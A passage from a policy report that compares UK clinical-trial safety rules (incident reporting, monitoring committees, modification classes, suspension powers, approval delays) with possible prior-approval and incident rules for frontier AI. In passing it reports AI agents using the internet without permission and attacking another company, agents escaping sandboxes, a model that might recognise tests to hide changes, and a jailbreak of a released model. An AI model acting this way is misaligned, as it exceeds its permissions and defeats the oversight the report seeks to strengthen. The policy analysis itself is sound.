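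The investigator at each site must normally tell the sponsor about a serious event immediately, and never more than 24 hours after learning of it. The sponsor then has 7 days to report a fatal or life-threatening SUSAR to the MHRA, and another 8 days to supply missing details. It has 15 days to report any other SUSAR. The 7 and 15 days are counted from when the investigator sends the information, even if nobody at the sponsor has read it.

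Several rules make it harder for a sponsor to explain a reaction away. The sponsor cannot overrule an investigator who thinks the medicine may have caused the reaction, although it can add its own opinion. If the investigator cannot decide, the sponsor has to assume a link. Deaths usually count as unexpected even if the medicine has killed someone before. The sponsor also needs approval to add a reaction to the expected list, after which it no longer has to report each case individually.

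The sponsor also sends the MHRA an annual safety report on each medicine within 60 days of the end of the reporting year. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, the report covers the sponsor's trials of the medicine both in the UK and abroad. It records the serious events and reactions, the sponsor's response to them, and the medicine's overall safety. If the MHRA has concerns between reports, it can demand an up-to-date list within 30 days or sooner. The sponsor does not have to send SUSARs or annual reports to the ethics committee, so the committee that weighed the risks at the start may not learn what harm occurred.

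### AI incidents and their deadlines

The deadlines for AI incident reports in California, New York and the EU code of practice compare with those for medicines as follows:

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK medicine trials | A SUSAR | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
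| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| UK law on frontier AI | Nothing | None |

Most of the AI deadlines are as short as those for medicines, or shorter. Under the European code, copying a model's weights out of the company counts as a cybersecurity breach. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

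A developer in Britain would generally have to report a leak of personal data to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, as any company would. But if an agent escaped from a test without affecting personal data, the developer would probably have no duty to report it.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Most of California's incident categories require actual harm. Drug reporting also focuses on harm, but a suspected link to the drug is enough, and the sponsor has to write down in advance what it expects to go wrong. Before its staff used a new model, a developer could likewise list known faults, such as deleting the wrong file or falsely claiming to have run a test, and then report anything new or worse. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 15 days, the report would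 have been due weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the MHRA's guidance, a reaction can generally go on the list only if researchers have seen it more than once and have reasonable evidence that the medicine caused it. An AI regulator could copy that rule to keep developers from listing every conceivable fault. It could also make some behaviour, such as an escape from a sandbox, reportable every time.

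The volume of reports would be harder to manage. A trial has an investigator at each site and a limited number of participants, whereas a model may carry out millions of tasks with only automated monitoring. A regulator that asked for a report of every unusual event would receive more than it could review.

California's quarterly summaries are more frequent than the annual drug report, but the developer does not have to list each serious event in them.

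### Independent committees that watch the results

In many trials, neither patients nor staff know who is taking the medicine and who is taking a placebo. This keeps expectations from influencing the results, but it can hide harm. If ten patients have heart attacks, the staff cannot tell whether nine of them were on the drug. An independent data monitoring committee can look at the treatment allocations without revealing them to anyone else. It then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or end the trial.

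The MHRA does not require a committee for every trial, but its guidance says that it strongly encourages one when the trial measures success by counting deaths or serious illnesses and the sponsor wants an exemption from reporting each as a SUSAR. To report them individually, the sponsor would have to find out which treatment each patient had received, and doing this repeatedly could spoil the trial. The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's advice, but the MHRA expects it to discuss, in documents the MHRA sees, any recommendations that affect safety.

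AI developers have no treatment allocations to hide, so the original reason for these committees mostly doesn't apply, but their independence would still be useful. A small outside group could review the logs of a model's internal use every few weeks and recommend whether the company should continue. Its members would have to sign confidentiality agreements, because the logs would contain trade secrets. The group could notice slow changes, such as a rise in attempts to get round restrictions. The company would still need automated monitors to catch an agent that does its damage in ten minutes, because the group would meet too rarely to do so.

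### Acting first and asking afterwards

If participants face an immediate hazard, the sponsor and the investigator can take urgent safety measures without waiting for approval, such as stopping the medicine, lowering the dose or adding a blood test. They must then notify the authorities within 7 days, up from 3 days before April 2026. The longer limit gives the sponsor time to write a fuller account, but the MHRA may learn later about a danger that also affects other trials.

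Any approval rule for AI would need this exception, because a developer that finds an agent attacking another company should be able to disconnect it without waiting for approval. The exception would have to cover only steps that reduce the danger. Otherwise, a company under cyber attack could claim that it urgently needed to give its newest model more access to defend itself.

### Which changes need approval

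A sponsor can change a trial after approval, but what it has to do first depends on the kind of change. *Clinical trials for medicines* sets out these classes:

| Class | What it covers | What the sponsor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial modification | A change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data | Get approval first. The authorities have 35 days to make a first decision. |
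| Route B substantial modification | A change that fits a fixed list, or that EU or US regulators have already approved, with no new significant safety concern | Get approval first. The MHRA normally approves it automatically within 14 days, but any ethics review can take 35. |
| Modification of an important detail | A change the authorities should know about, such as new contact details for the sponsor | Notify them. |
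| Minor modification | Any other change | Keep a record. |

The Route B list includes some changes that sound important, such as a new primary objective for the trial, but the MHRA can still insist on a full review of any change on the list. If a change is so large that it amounts to a different trial, the sponsor has to submit a new application. The MHRA or the ethics committee can also order a change, normally with at least 7 days' notice so that the sponsor can object.

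The sponsor decides which class a change belongs to and documents its reasons. If it wrongly claims Route B, the MHRA has 14 days to object and, if it does, reviews the change under Route A. A sponsor that treats a substantial change as minor is harder to catch, because it does not have to tell anyone at the time. The MHRA would have to find the mistake in the sponsor's records, which it can ask to see.

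### A model that changes three times in a month

Suppose a regulator has approved a new model for internal use at a British company. The model can read and edit the code of one project, and a monitor pauses it whenever it attempts something unauthorised. In the first week, the company trains the model further on company software. In the second, it lets the model browse the web and start jobs on the company's computing cluster. In the third, engineers complain about constant interruptions, so the company makes the monitor less sensitive.

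The new tools are the easiest change to classify. A browser lets the model affect people outside the company, and access to the cluster may let it start training other models. Both would need approval under any test like Route A's. A tool that only searched the company's staff handbook could reasonably count as a minor change.

The company should need approval to weaken the monitor, but should be free to strengthen it immediately and tell the regulator afterwards. Many changes strengthen it in some ways and weaken it in others. For example, a new monitor might catch more attempts to steal passwords but miss more attempts to delete files. The regulator would then need test results for both the old and new monitors, because the company's claim that the new one is an improvement would not be enough.

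Further training is the hardest change to classify because the company cannot tell from the training material how much the model's abilities or behaviour have changed. It has to test the new version first. A cautious rule would treat further training as substantial unless the results on an agreed set of tests stayed within limits set beforehand. Even then, a model that recognised the tests could make the change look smaller than it was.

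The company could describe each change as modest, but by the end of the month it would have a more capable model with internet access and weaker supervision. Kwon and Casper's worry about daily adjustments applies here too. The regulator should therefore compare the whole arrangement with the last version it approved, not the previous week's. The UK trial rules partly do this. A sponsor can combine several changes in one application, and the MHRA approves it automatically only if every change qualifies for Route B.

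In the UK system, the company would make the first decision about all three changes. That seems workable for small changes if the regulator can inspect a log of each version of the model with its tools, permissions and safeguards. For the most dangerous changes, it would be safer not to let the company decide. A published list could require approval for internet access, permission to train other models and any weakening of a monitor.

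The 35-day limit would not suit a product that changes every week. Regulators could approve a range of changes in advance, as they already do with a trial's planned dose increases. The company could then retrain the model within that range and would have to apply only for changes outside it.

### How the MHRA stops a trial

Under the 2004 Regulations, the MHRA can suspend or end a trial if it has objective grounds to think the sponsor is no longer meeting the conditions of approval, or if it has information that raises doubts about the trial's safety or scientific validity. It must first give the sponsor a week to respond, unless participants face an imminent risk. Since April 2026 it has also been able to stop part of a trial, so it might halt the highest dose while patients on a lower dose continue.

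A sponsor can also pause its own trial, but it needs approval to resume, because the Health Research Authority classes both a temporary halt and the restart as substantial modifications. Someone independent therefore checks that the sponsor has fixed the problem. OpenAI needed nobody's approval when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

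### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

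The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein cites, the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, reporting that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit.

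Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report and called the government's response "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The published evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic itself or from Moussouris, who got the report from Anthropic.

On 26 June the US government allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic's foreign staff could use it again too. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July after being unavailable for nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 was still available only to government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*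 (2026).

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the government needed to cut off everyone's access to the model.

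### What the June order lacked

The Commerce Department acted as quickly as a safety regulator would need to in an emergency, but it was subject to few of the safeguards that apply to the MHRA. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. The essay also casts doubt on the idea that a company exports a model by answering a user's question, because the user never receives the underlying technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

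Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. The order allowed Anthropic's American staff to use both models internally. By contrast, an MHRA suspension applies to the trial itself, whoever the participants are.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in statute. It has begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to act, much as the definition of "serious" determines which drug reactions must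 be reported quickly. The regulator would be wise to get independent advice on the thresholds, because the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June order turned a voluntary American testing framework into licensing in practice. UK law has no power designed to stop a frontier model, although a Commons committee has called for one. British users lost access to Fable 5 in June and regained it in July because of decisions in Washington.

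### What an order to stop cannot reach

When the MHRA stops a trial, staff stop giving doses and can lock away the remaining stock. The drug may go on harming people who have already taken it, but nobody new is exposed. Anthropic was able to do something similar in June because its customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, or a thief had copied them, the order would have stopped only the people who chose to obey it. Suspension therefore comes too late once a model's weights are published, so any check has to happen before then.

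Some of a model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secure. The Harvard Law Review essay describes distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Three days of public access to Fable 5 may not have allowed much copying, but a long pilot would give a dishonest partner more time.

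An order to stop internal use would depend almost entirely on the developer's own systems. The developer would have to find every running copy of the model, cancel its passwords and access keys, and end any automated jobs it had started. The regulator could not see from outside whether this had worked, and a model with administrator access might have created accounts that nobody knew about. Software the model had written would remain in use, and so would any later model it had helped train.

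A complete ban could also keep out the people trying to fix the model. Rozenshtein raised this problem in June about export controls on the weights, which could have shut out foreign researchers whose help Anthropic needed. An order to stop internal use could let a few named staff keep studying the model on an isolated network.

A regulator could test in advance whether a company can stop a model in an emergency. As a condition of approval, it could require the company to run a shutdown drill with an inspector present. The company would have to halt every copy of the model within a set time, show that the old access keys no longer worked, and account for every job the model had left running.

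## The time and cost of prior approval

While waiting for permission, a sponsor cannot give anyone the medicine, and an AI developer under a similar rule could not let its staff use a new model. How much this matters depends on the length of the wait. In the UK, the MHRA's first review of a trial has taken from about two weeks to several months under the same legal limit. This variation makes it possible to separate the delay caused by requiring permission from the delay caused by having too few people to grant it.

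### The backlog of 2023

Phase 1 units used to get a first reply from the MHRA within 15 days, half the legal limit, according to a survey presented at the *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*. In 2022, two-thirds of the units reported that half of their applications had waited 30 days for a first reply. Many experienced assessors and inspectors had left the agency.

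The delays then became much worse. The figures below come from O'Shaughnessy's *Commercial clinical trials in the UK* (2023), a review for the government by a former health minister; the MHRA's *Performance Metrics* (2023); The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* (2025); and the MHRA's latest data (2026). They are not all comparable, because only some measure the time to full approval, which includes the ethics review and the sponsor's answers to questions.

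| Period | Measure | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Median time to full approval under combined review | 61 |
| July 2023 | Average first review by the MHRA, trials in patients | 119 |
| July 2023 | Average first review by the MHRA, phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers | 51 |
| 2025 | Average time to full approval | 41 |
| September 2026 | Median MHRA assessment of a new application | 29 |

In July 2023 the MHRA received 74 new applications and assessed 38. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the MHRA (2023) said that 311 applications were waiting and that the longest review that year had taken 237 days. At July's pace, the queue would have taken about eight months to clear even with no new applications. The agency added resources and assessed 320 applications in August. By the autumn, it was meeting the legal time limits for all applications submitted after 1 September.

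The law did not change between July and August. The MHRA had thirty days for a first review throughout, so a shortage of reviewers probably accounts for most of the three months that patient trials waited beyond that. The ethics committees worked under the same regulations and did not have a comparable backlog. O'Shaughnessy reports that they finished 97% of full reviews within 60 days between April and September 2022. The MHRA's reviews may have become less careful as it recovered, since these counts don't show whether assessors read 320 files in August as carefully as 38 in July.

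The old rule that treated the MHRA's silence as approval seems to have helped sponsors little, though in theory it should have protected many of them. One large company told O'Shaughnessy that MHRA delays had held up enrolment in 13 trials.

### What the wait costs with enough reviewers

In September 2026 the MHRA assessed 97% of initial applications on time, including those for studies of medical devices. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports that ethics committees completed 99.8% of their reviews of medicine trials within their 60-day target in 2025, and that the median review took 29 days.

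The MHRA's median review time is 29 days, one day under the limit. The limit was the same when phase 1 units were getting answers in 15 days, so a deadline can prevent a backlog and still become the normal length of a review. Anyone who sets a time limit for AI reviews should expect reviewers to use most of it.

The April 2026 reforms came with a faster route for some early trials. Stevens & Bolton's *Modernising UK clinical trials* (2026) describes a 14-day assessment for phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, separate from the notification scheme, which first-in-human trials cannot use. *New UK clinical trials regulations* (Broad, McAdams and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 14-day route to the MHRA alone. The sponsor still needs an ethics opinion, so dosing starts sooner only if the ethics committee is also quick. The ethics service's fast track took a median of 16 days in August 2022 and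 27 days in September.

These figures exclude any time spent getting scientific advice from the MHRA, which sponsors can request before they apply. In September 2026 the median request took 67 working days across all types of product. Advice is optional, and sponsors presumably seek it because a better application is less likely to fail, but a company with an unusual medicine may feel that it has little choice.

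### Why commercial trials declined

The number of people who joined commercial studies supported by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main public funder of health research, fell by 44% between 2017–18 and 2021–22, from about 50,000 a year to 28,000. When O'Shaughnessy investigated why, the most common complaint he heard was that regulators, especially the MHRA, had lost capacity. He called cuts to regulators a major cause of slow approval and set-up.

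Slow approval is unlikely to explain most of that fall. Companies reported the MHRA backlog from the start of 2022, when the period was nearly over. The number of commercial studies in the institute's portfolio reached a seven-year high in 2021–22, so the average study was recruiting fewer people. In Greater Manchester, under the same regulator and law, commercial recruitment rose by 44% over the same four years.

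O'Shaughnessy named many other causes. Hospitals negotiated their own prices and contracts, and often ran checks one after another that they could have run at the same time. Companies reopened agreed terms. Staff had little incentive to take part in commercial research, and the health service did not make it a priority. COVID-19 research displaced other trials, and British research recovered from the pandemic more slowly than research elsewhere in Europe.

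Later figures also suggest that approval was only part of the problem. *UK decline in commercial clinical trials continues* (Moran, 2025) reported a further 25% fall in recruitment over two years in which the MHRA mostly met its deadlines. But a backlog can still do damage after it has cleared. O'Shaughnessy describes a spiral in which global companies give Britain fewer trial places after it misses a target, then fewer again the next year.

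Most of the delay now comes after approval. The UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026) show that every study counted in March 2026 was approved on time. But in October 2025 only 49% of studies had opened to recruitment within 60 days of approval, against a target of 90%. The median time from application to first participant was 122 days in mid-2025 (Clinical Trials Arena, 2026). If approval takes about 40 of those days, it accounts for about a third of the wait.

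### Academic trials after the European directive

The 2004 Regulations implemented a European directive and applied to universities as well as drug companies. A 2007 guide for researchers, *Review of new regulations for the conduct of clinical trials*, lists what a sponsor had to provide, including a European registration number, an application form, the trial plan and a fee. A drug company could employ specialists to do this work across many trials, while a hospital doctor running a single trial might have to learn it from scratch.

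*Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* found no sudden change in development times after the directive, and almost no correlation (0.04) between the year development began and how long it took. This is some evidence that the rules did not slow drug development as a whole. We can infer little about universities from it, because the study covered only drugs that reached the market and would have missed, for example, an academic who gave up on comparing two old medicines because of the paperwork.

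Academic research in general has stayed strong. About 98% of patients recruited through the institute's portfolio in 2021–22 were in studies with a non-commercial sponsor. But the portfolio includes studies that do not test medicines, and these regulations never applied to those.

### Fourteen, thirty or sixty days for a frontier model

A month is a small part of the years it takes to develop a drug, but developers replace frontier models every few months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, released Fable 5 on 9 June and launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 63 and 105 days. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna 88 days after its preview of GPT-5.6. The three intervals average about 85 days, and counting every smaller release would shorten them.

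Companies rarely publish the date on which staff first use a model. For Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between general internal access on 24 February and the announcement. One model is a weak basis for a typical figure, but it is enough to illustrate the effect of a review. Suppose the review had begun on 24 February and staff had been unable to use the model until it ended:

| Length of review | Staff could start | Internal use left before 7 April | Share of an 85-day release interval |
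|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 March | 28 days | 16% |
| 30 days | 26 March | 12 days | 35% |
| 60 days | 25 April | None | 71% |

A 14-day review would have left two-thirds of the internal testing period. A 30-day review would have forced Anthropic either to announce the model after less than two weeks of internal use or to delay the announcement. With a 60-day review, staff could not have begun using the model until 18 days after the announcement date, and keeping six weeks of internal use would have moved the announcement to 6 June.

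These delays would not necessarily add up from one model to the next. A company can train its next model while a reviewer examines the current one, so a 30-day review might delay every launch by 30 days without lengthening the interval between launches. The exception is a model that helps to build its successor, because delaying the first slows work on the second.

A review could also begin before training ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file with an auditor a digital fingerprint of each model snapshot, then wait a fixed number of days before using that snapshot for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Training would continue during the wait, so staff would use a snapshot slightly older than the latest one. Banning training during that time would give developers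 a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay measures

As well as its 14-day wait, Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

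The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining begins, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

The same group's model gives much larger effects if every new AI system must wait before it can help with AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

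| Wait before each new model is used for AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland's range is for 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that the totals are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be needed once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the modelled delay. All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will automate research, and Lifland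 stresses that the range of outcomes is wide.

These numbers are estimates of how much later powerful AI will arrive, whereas a review is meant to find out whether a particular model is safe to use. A six-week review would give testers six weeks with a finished model. A six-week delay before pretraining would give the company time to improve its security, but the model would not yet exist for testers to examine. The estimate of two to three days therefore does not show that a six-week review would achieve almost nothing or cost a developer almost nothing.

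### Who would do the reviewing

AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or at least 15 a year. The MHRA received about that many new trial applications in a single week of July 2023. The comparison is rough because AISI runs its own experiments, while the MHRA reviews applications. At 15 models a year, AISI's annual funding of £66 million comes to roughly £4 million per model, although the money also pays for research.

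The number of new models therefore looks manageable, but changes to them could be the greater burden. In October 2023 sponsors sent the MHRA 63 new applications and 479 requests for substantial changes to existing trials, nearly eight for each new application. At the height of the backlog, the MHRA took an average of 95 days to assess a change. An internal model may change every week, so a regulator that reviewed each change separately could need far more staff than the number of new models suggests.

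A backlog would also do more harm in AI than in drug trials. A 119-day wait was expensive for a drug company, but its medicine was still worth testing afterwards. An AI developer that releases a new model about every 85 days might have a successor ready before the reviewer had finished assessing the original.

Fees don't guarantee enough reviewers. The MHRA charges sponsors for applications and still fell behind when experienced assessors left. An AI regulator would have to compete with developers to recruit from a small group of people. Relying on one institution would also be risky. AISI stopped most of its evaluations for about nine weeks after its agents reached real people in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models before it resumed. If the law had required AISI's approval, those launches might have had to wait until AISI repaired its systems.

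### What a delay withholds, and what a deadline gives

Delay harms patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a month's delay to a useful model could lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. Amodei still argues for slower progress, because he thinks building AI too fast is reckless. Losing trials also costs money. O'Shaughnessy estimates that the fall in commercial recruitment deprived the National Health Service of £570 million in income and £360 million in savings on treatment.

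Companies can also run their trials in other countries. One drug company told O'Shaughnessy that Britain was the second slowest of the 18 European countries where it ran trials. Spain required permission under the same European directive, yet it started more commercial trials than Britain in 2021. It had set strict approval deadlines by royal decree, which reportedly cut set-up times by 15% in the first year. Companies seem to have objected more to the uncertain timing of approval than to the requirement itself.

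A frontier developer could work around a British delay more easily than a drug company can, by letting its staff in California use the model immediately and making only its London office wait. The review would then protect few people and put British staff at a disadvantage. A separate fear is that Britain would lose access to foreign models.

A fixed period would at least be easier for developers to plan around than recent American practice. The June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's customers without warning for nearly three weeks. A scheduled 14-day review would have been shorter, and the company could have told its customers in advance.

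A scheduled review sets a developer back less if the developer can do other useful work in the meantime. O'Shaughnessy wanted hospitals to do their checks while the regulators were reviewing a trial. An AI developer could similarly use the time for outside red-teaming, work on its safeguards and tests of its monitors, most of which it would have to do before release anyway. It would lose the work its staff could have done with the new model. That could be a serious loss at a company whose models write most of its code, but the staff would still have the previous model, which was the company's best until a few weeks earlier.

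## Proposals for a UK rule on AI testing before release

People who want governments to license frontier AI often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identified the conditions the FDA's system depends on and examined whether AI meets them. They concluded that AI may not meet them yet, but that this could change.

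They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. Clinical trial authorisation fits this definition as well as marketing authorisation does. The tests required before a trial are laboratory and animal studies. A duty to report test results does not meet the definition by itself. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report some results but did not make any approval depend on them.

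The two parts reinforce each other. A company follows the regulator's rules on testing because it needs good results to get approval. It also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher standard for launching a product than the company does. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so even a successful one wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next medicine. A frontier developer would have at least as much reason to do so, because it releases a new model every few months.

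### Where the drug model fits badly

The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is that AI models vary more than drugs do. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can combine their results to learn how often it damages the liver. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and a fault in one version may reveal little about the next. The organisation using a model may also make decisions that affect the risk without having the developer's test results.

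An unreleased model is also more dangerous to keep than an unreleased drug. There is little risk that anyone will seize a medicine that failed in trials for another use, but a thief who copied a model's weights could use the model immediately. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some development work, such as a large training run or the operation of a large data centre, should need approval before the deployment stage. That would go further than clinical trial law, which does not cover laboratory work.

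Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem in the kind of uncertainty that AI involves. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign odds to them. With AI, regulators may not even be able to list all the possible events. Red-teaming helps less than it seems to, because testers look for failures they have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule because someone has imagined the end of the world.

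Their account of drug regulation assumes large samples and familiar side effects, so it fits the decision to sell a medicine better than the decision to give it to the first volunteer. Nobody could have reliably estimated the odds of what happened in the TGN1412 trial, and trial rules deal with this kind of uncertainty mainly by keeping the first exposure small. The lack of reliable odds is therefore a weaker objection to authorising AI tests than to authorising AI products, as long as developers can also keep the first exposure small.

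Harm from AI can spread across borders more easily than harm from most medicines. If a country approves a bad drug, patients there suffer most of the harm, but an escaped AI agent or a stolen model can cause damage in countries with much stricter rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicines.

A regulator would also struggle to find out what developers were doing. A developer might show the regulator only some of the tests, change the model after approval, or never disclose the model. Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Banks are supervised more closely, and American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

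Large training runs are easier to spot, because they use so much computing power that at least the data centre's owner would probably notice. This would alert a regulator that a company was building a large model, but would not reveal when staff began to use it.

Carpenter and Ezell don't treat any of these problems as permanent. American drug law began with limited powers. In 1906 Congress let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but most drugs did not have to pass a review before sale until the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly teach regulators how to define a model and which tests are informative. Europe's drug standards were once looser than America's and then moved towards them, which counts against the fear that countries will compete to have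 the weakest rules.

The danger in learning slowly is that the worst accident might happen first. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this and cite researchers whose work suggests that catastrophic risks may need strict rules from the start. These include Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

### The AI bill that did not come

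The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised in its manifesto to ensure that companies developed and used frontier models safely. On 26 July Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a parliamentary committee that ministers had described the planned bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness thought this scope far too narrow because it would leave out systems already in use, such as ChatGPT, but it would have been about right for a rule on testing before release.

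The government put off its consultation on the bill, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not revive it. In April, a parliamentarian had asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in a written answer that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That would include a developer's use of AI in its own offices, but Narayan then discussed helping existing regulators improve their skills, and none of them is responsible for checking unreleased models.

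The attack on Hugging Face in July, the month Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, revived discussion of testing before release. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before deployment. Narayan (2026) made no commitment in a letter of 23 September to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

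On 14 September, between those two letters, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, published a much broader set of demands. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee's main complaint was that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

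Under a duty of due diligence, unlike a permission, the developer decides for itself when it has been careful enough and has to defend that decision only if something goes wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights includes pre-market testing by regulators in its chapter on the weaknesses of existing protection, but it was mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and redress, which affect people after a system is in use. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator whose rules cover the whole life of an AI system, according to the Committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Read literally, that would include the months before release.

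Sobel has also proposed his own bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would provide for monitoring and restricting work on precursors to such systems, and people who broke the ban would face large fines or prison. Such a ban would apply before any internal use, but it would not cover models that fell short of the definition.

In October the government chose a narrower approach, which was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already before Parliament. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Narayan, in a speech on 12 October, promised amendments on AI-driven threats and "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Near misses are an important addition because California's definition of an incident mostly excludes them. Carla Baker of the security company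 Palo Alto Networks said the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident".

The government tabled the AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with further regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it goes much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and punish those that refuse. She objects that Parliament would have barely a day to scrutinise it.

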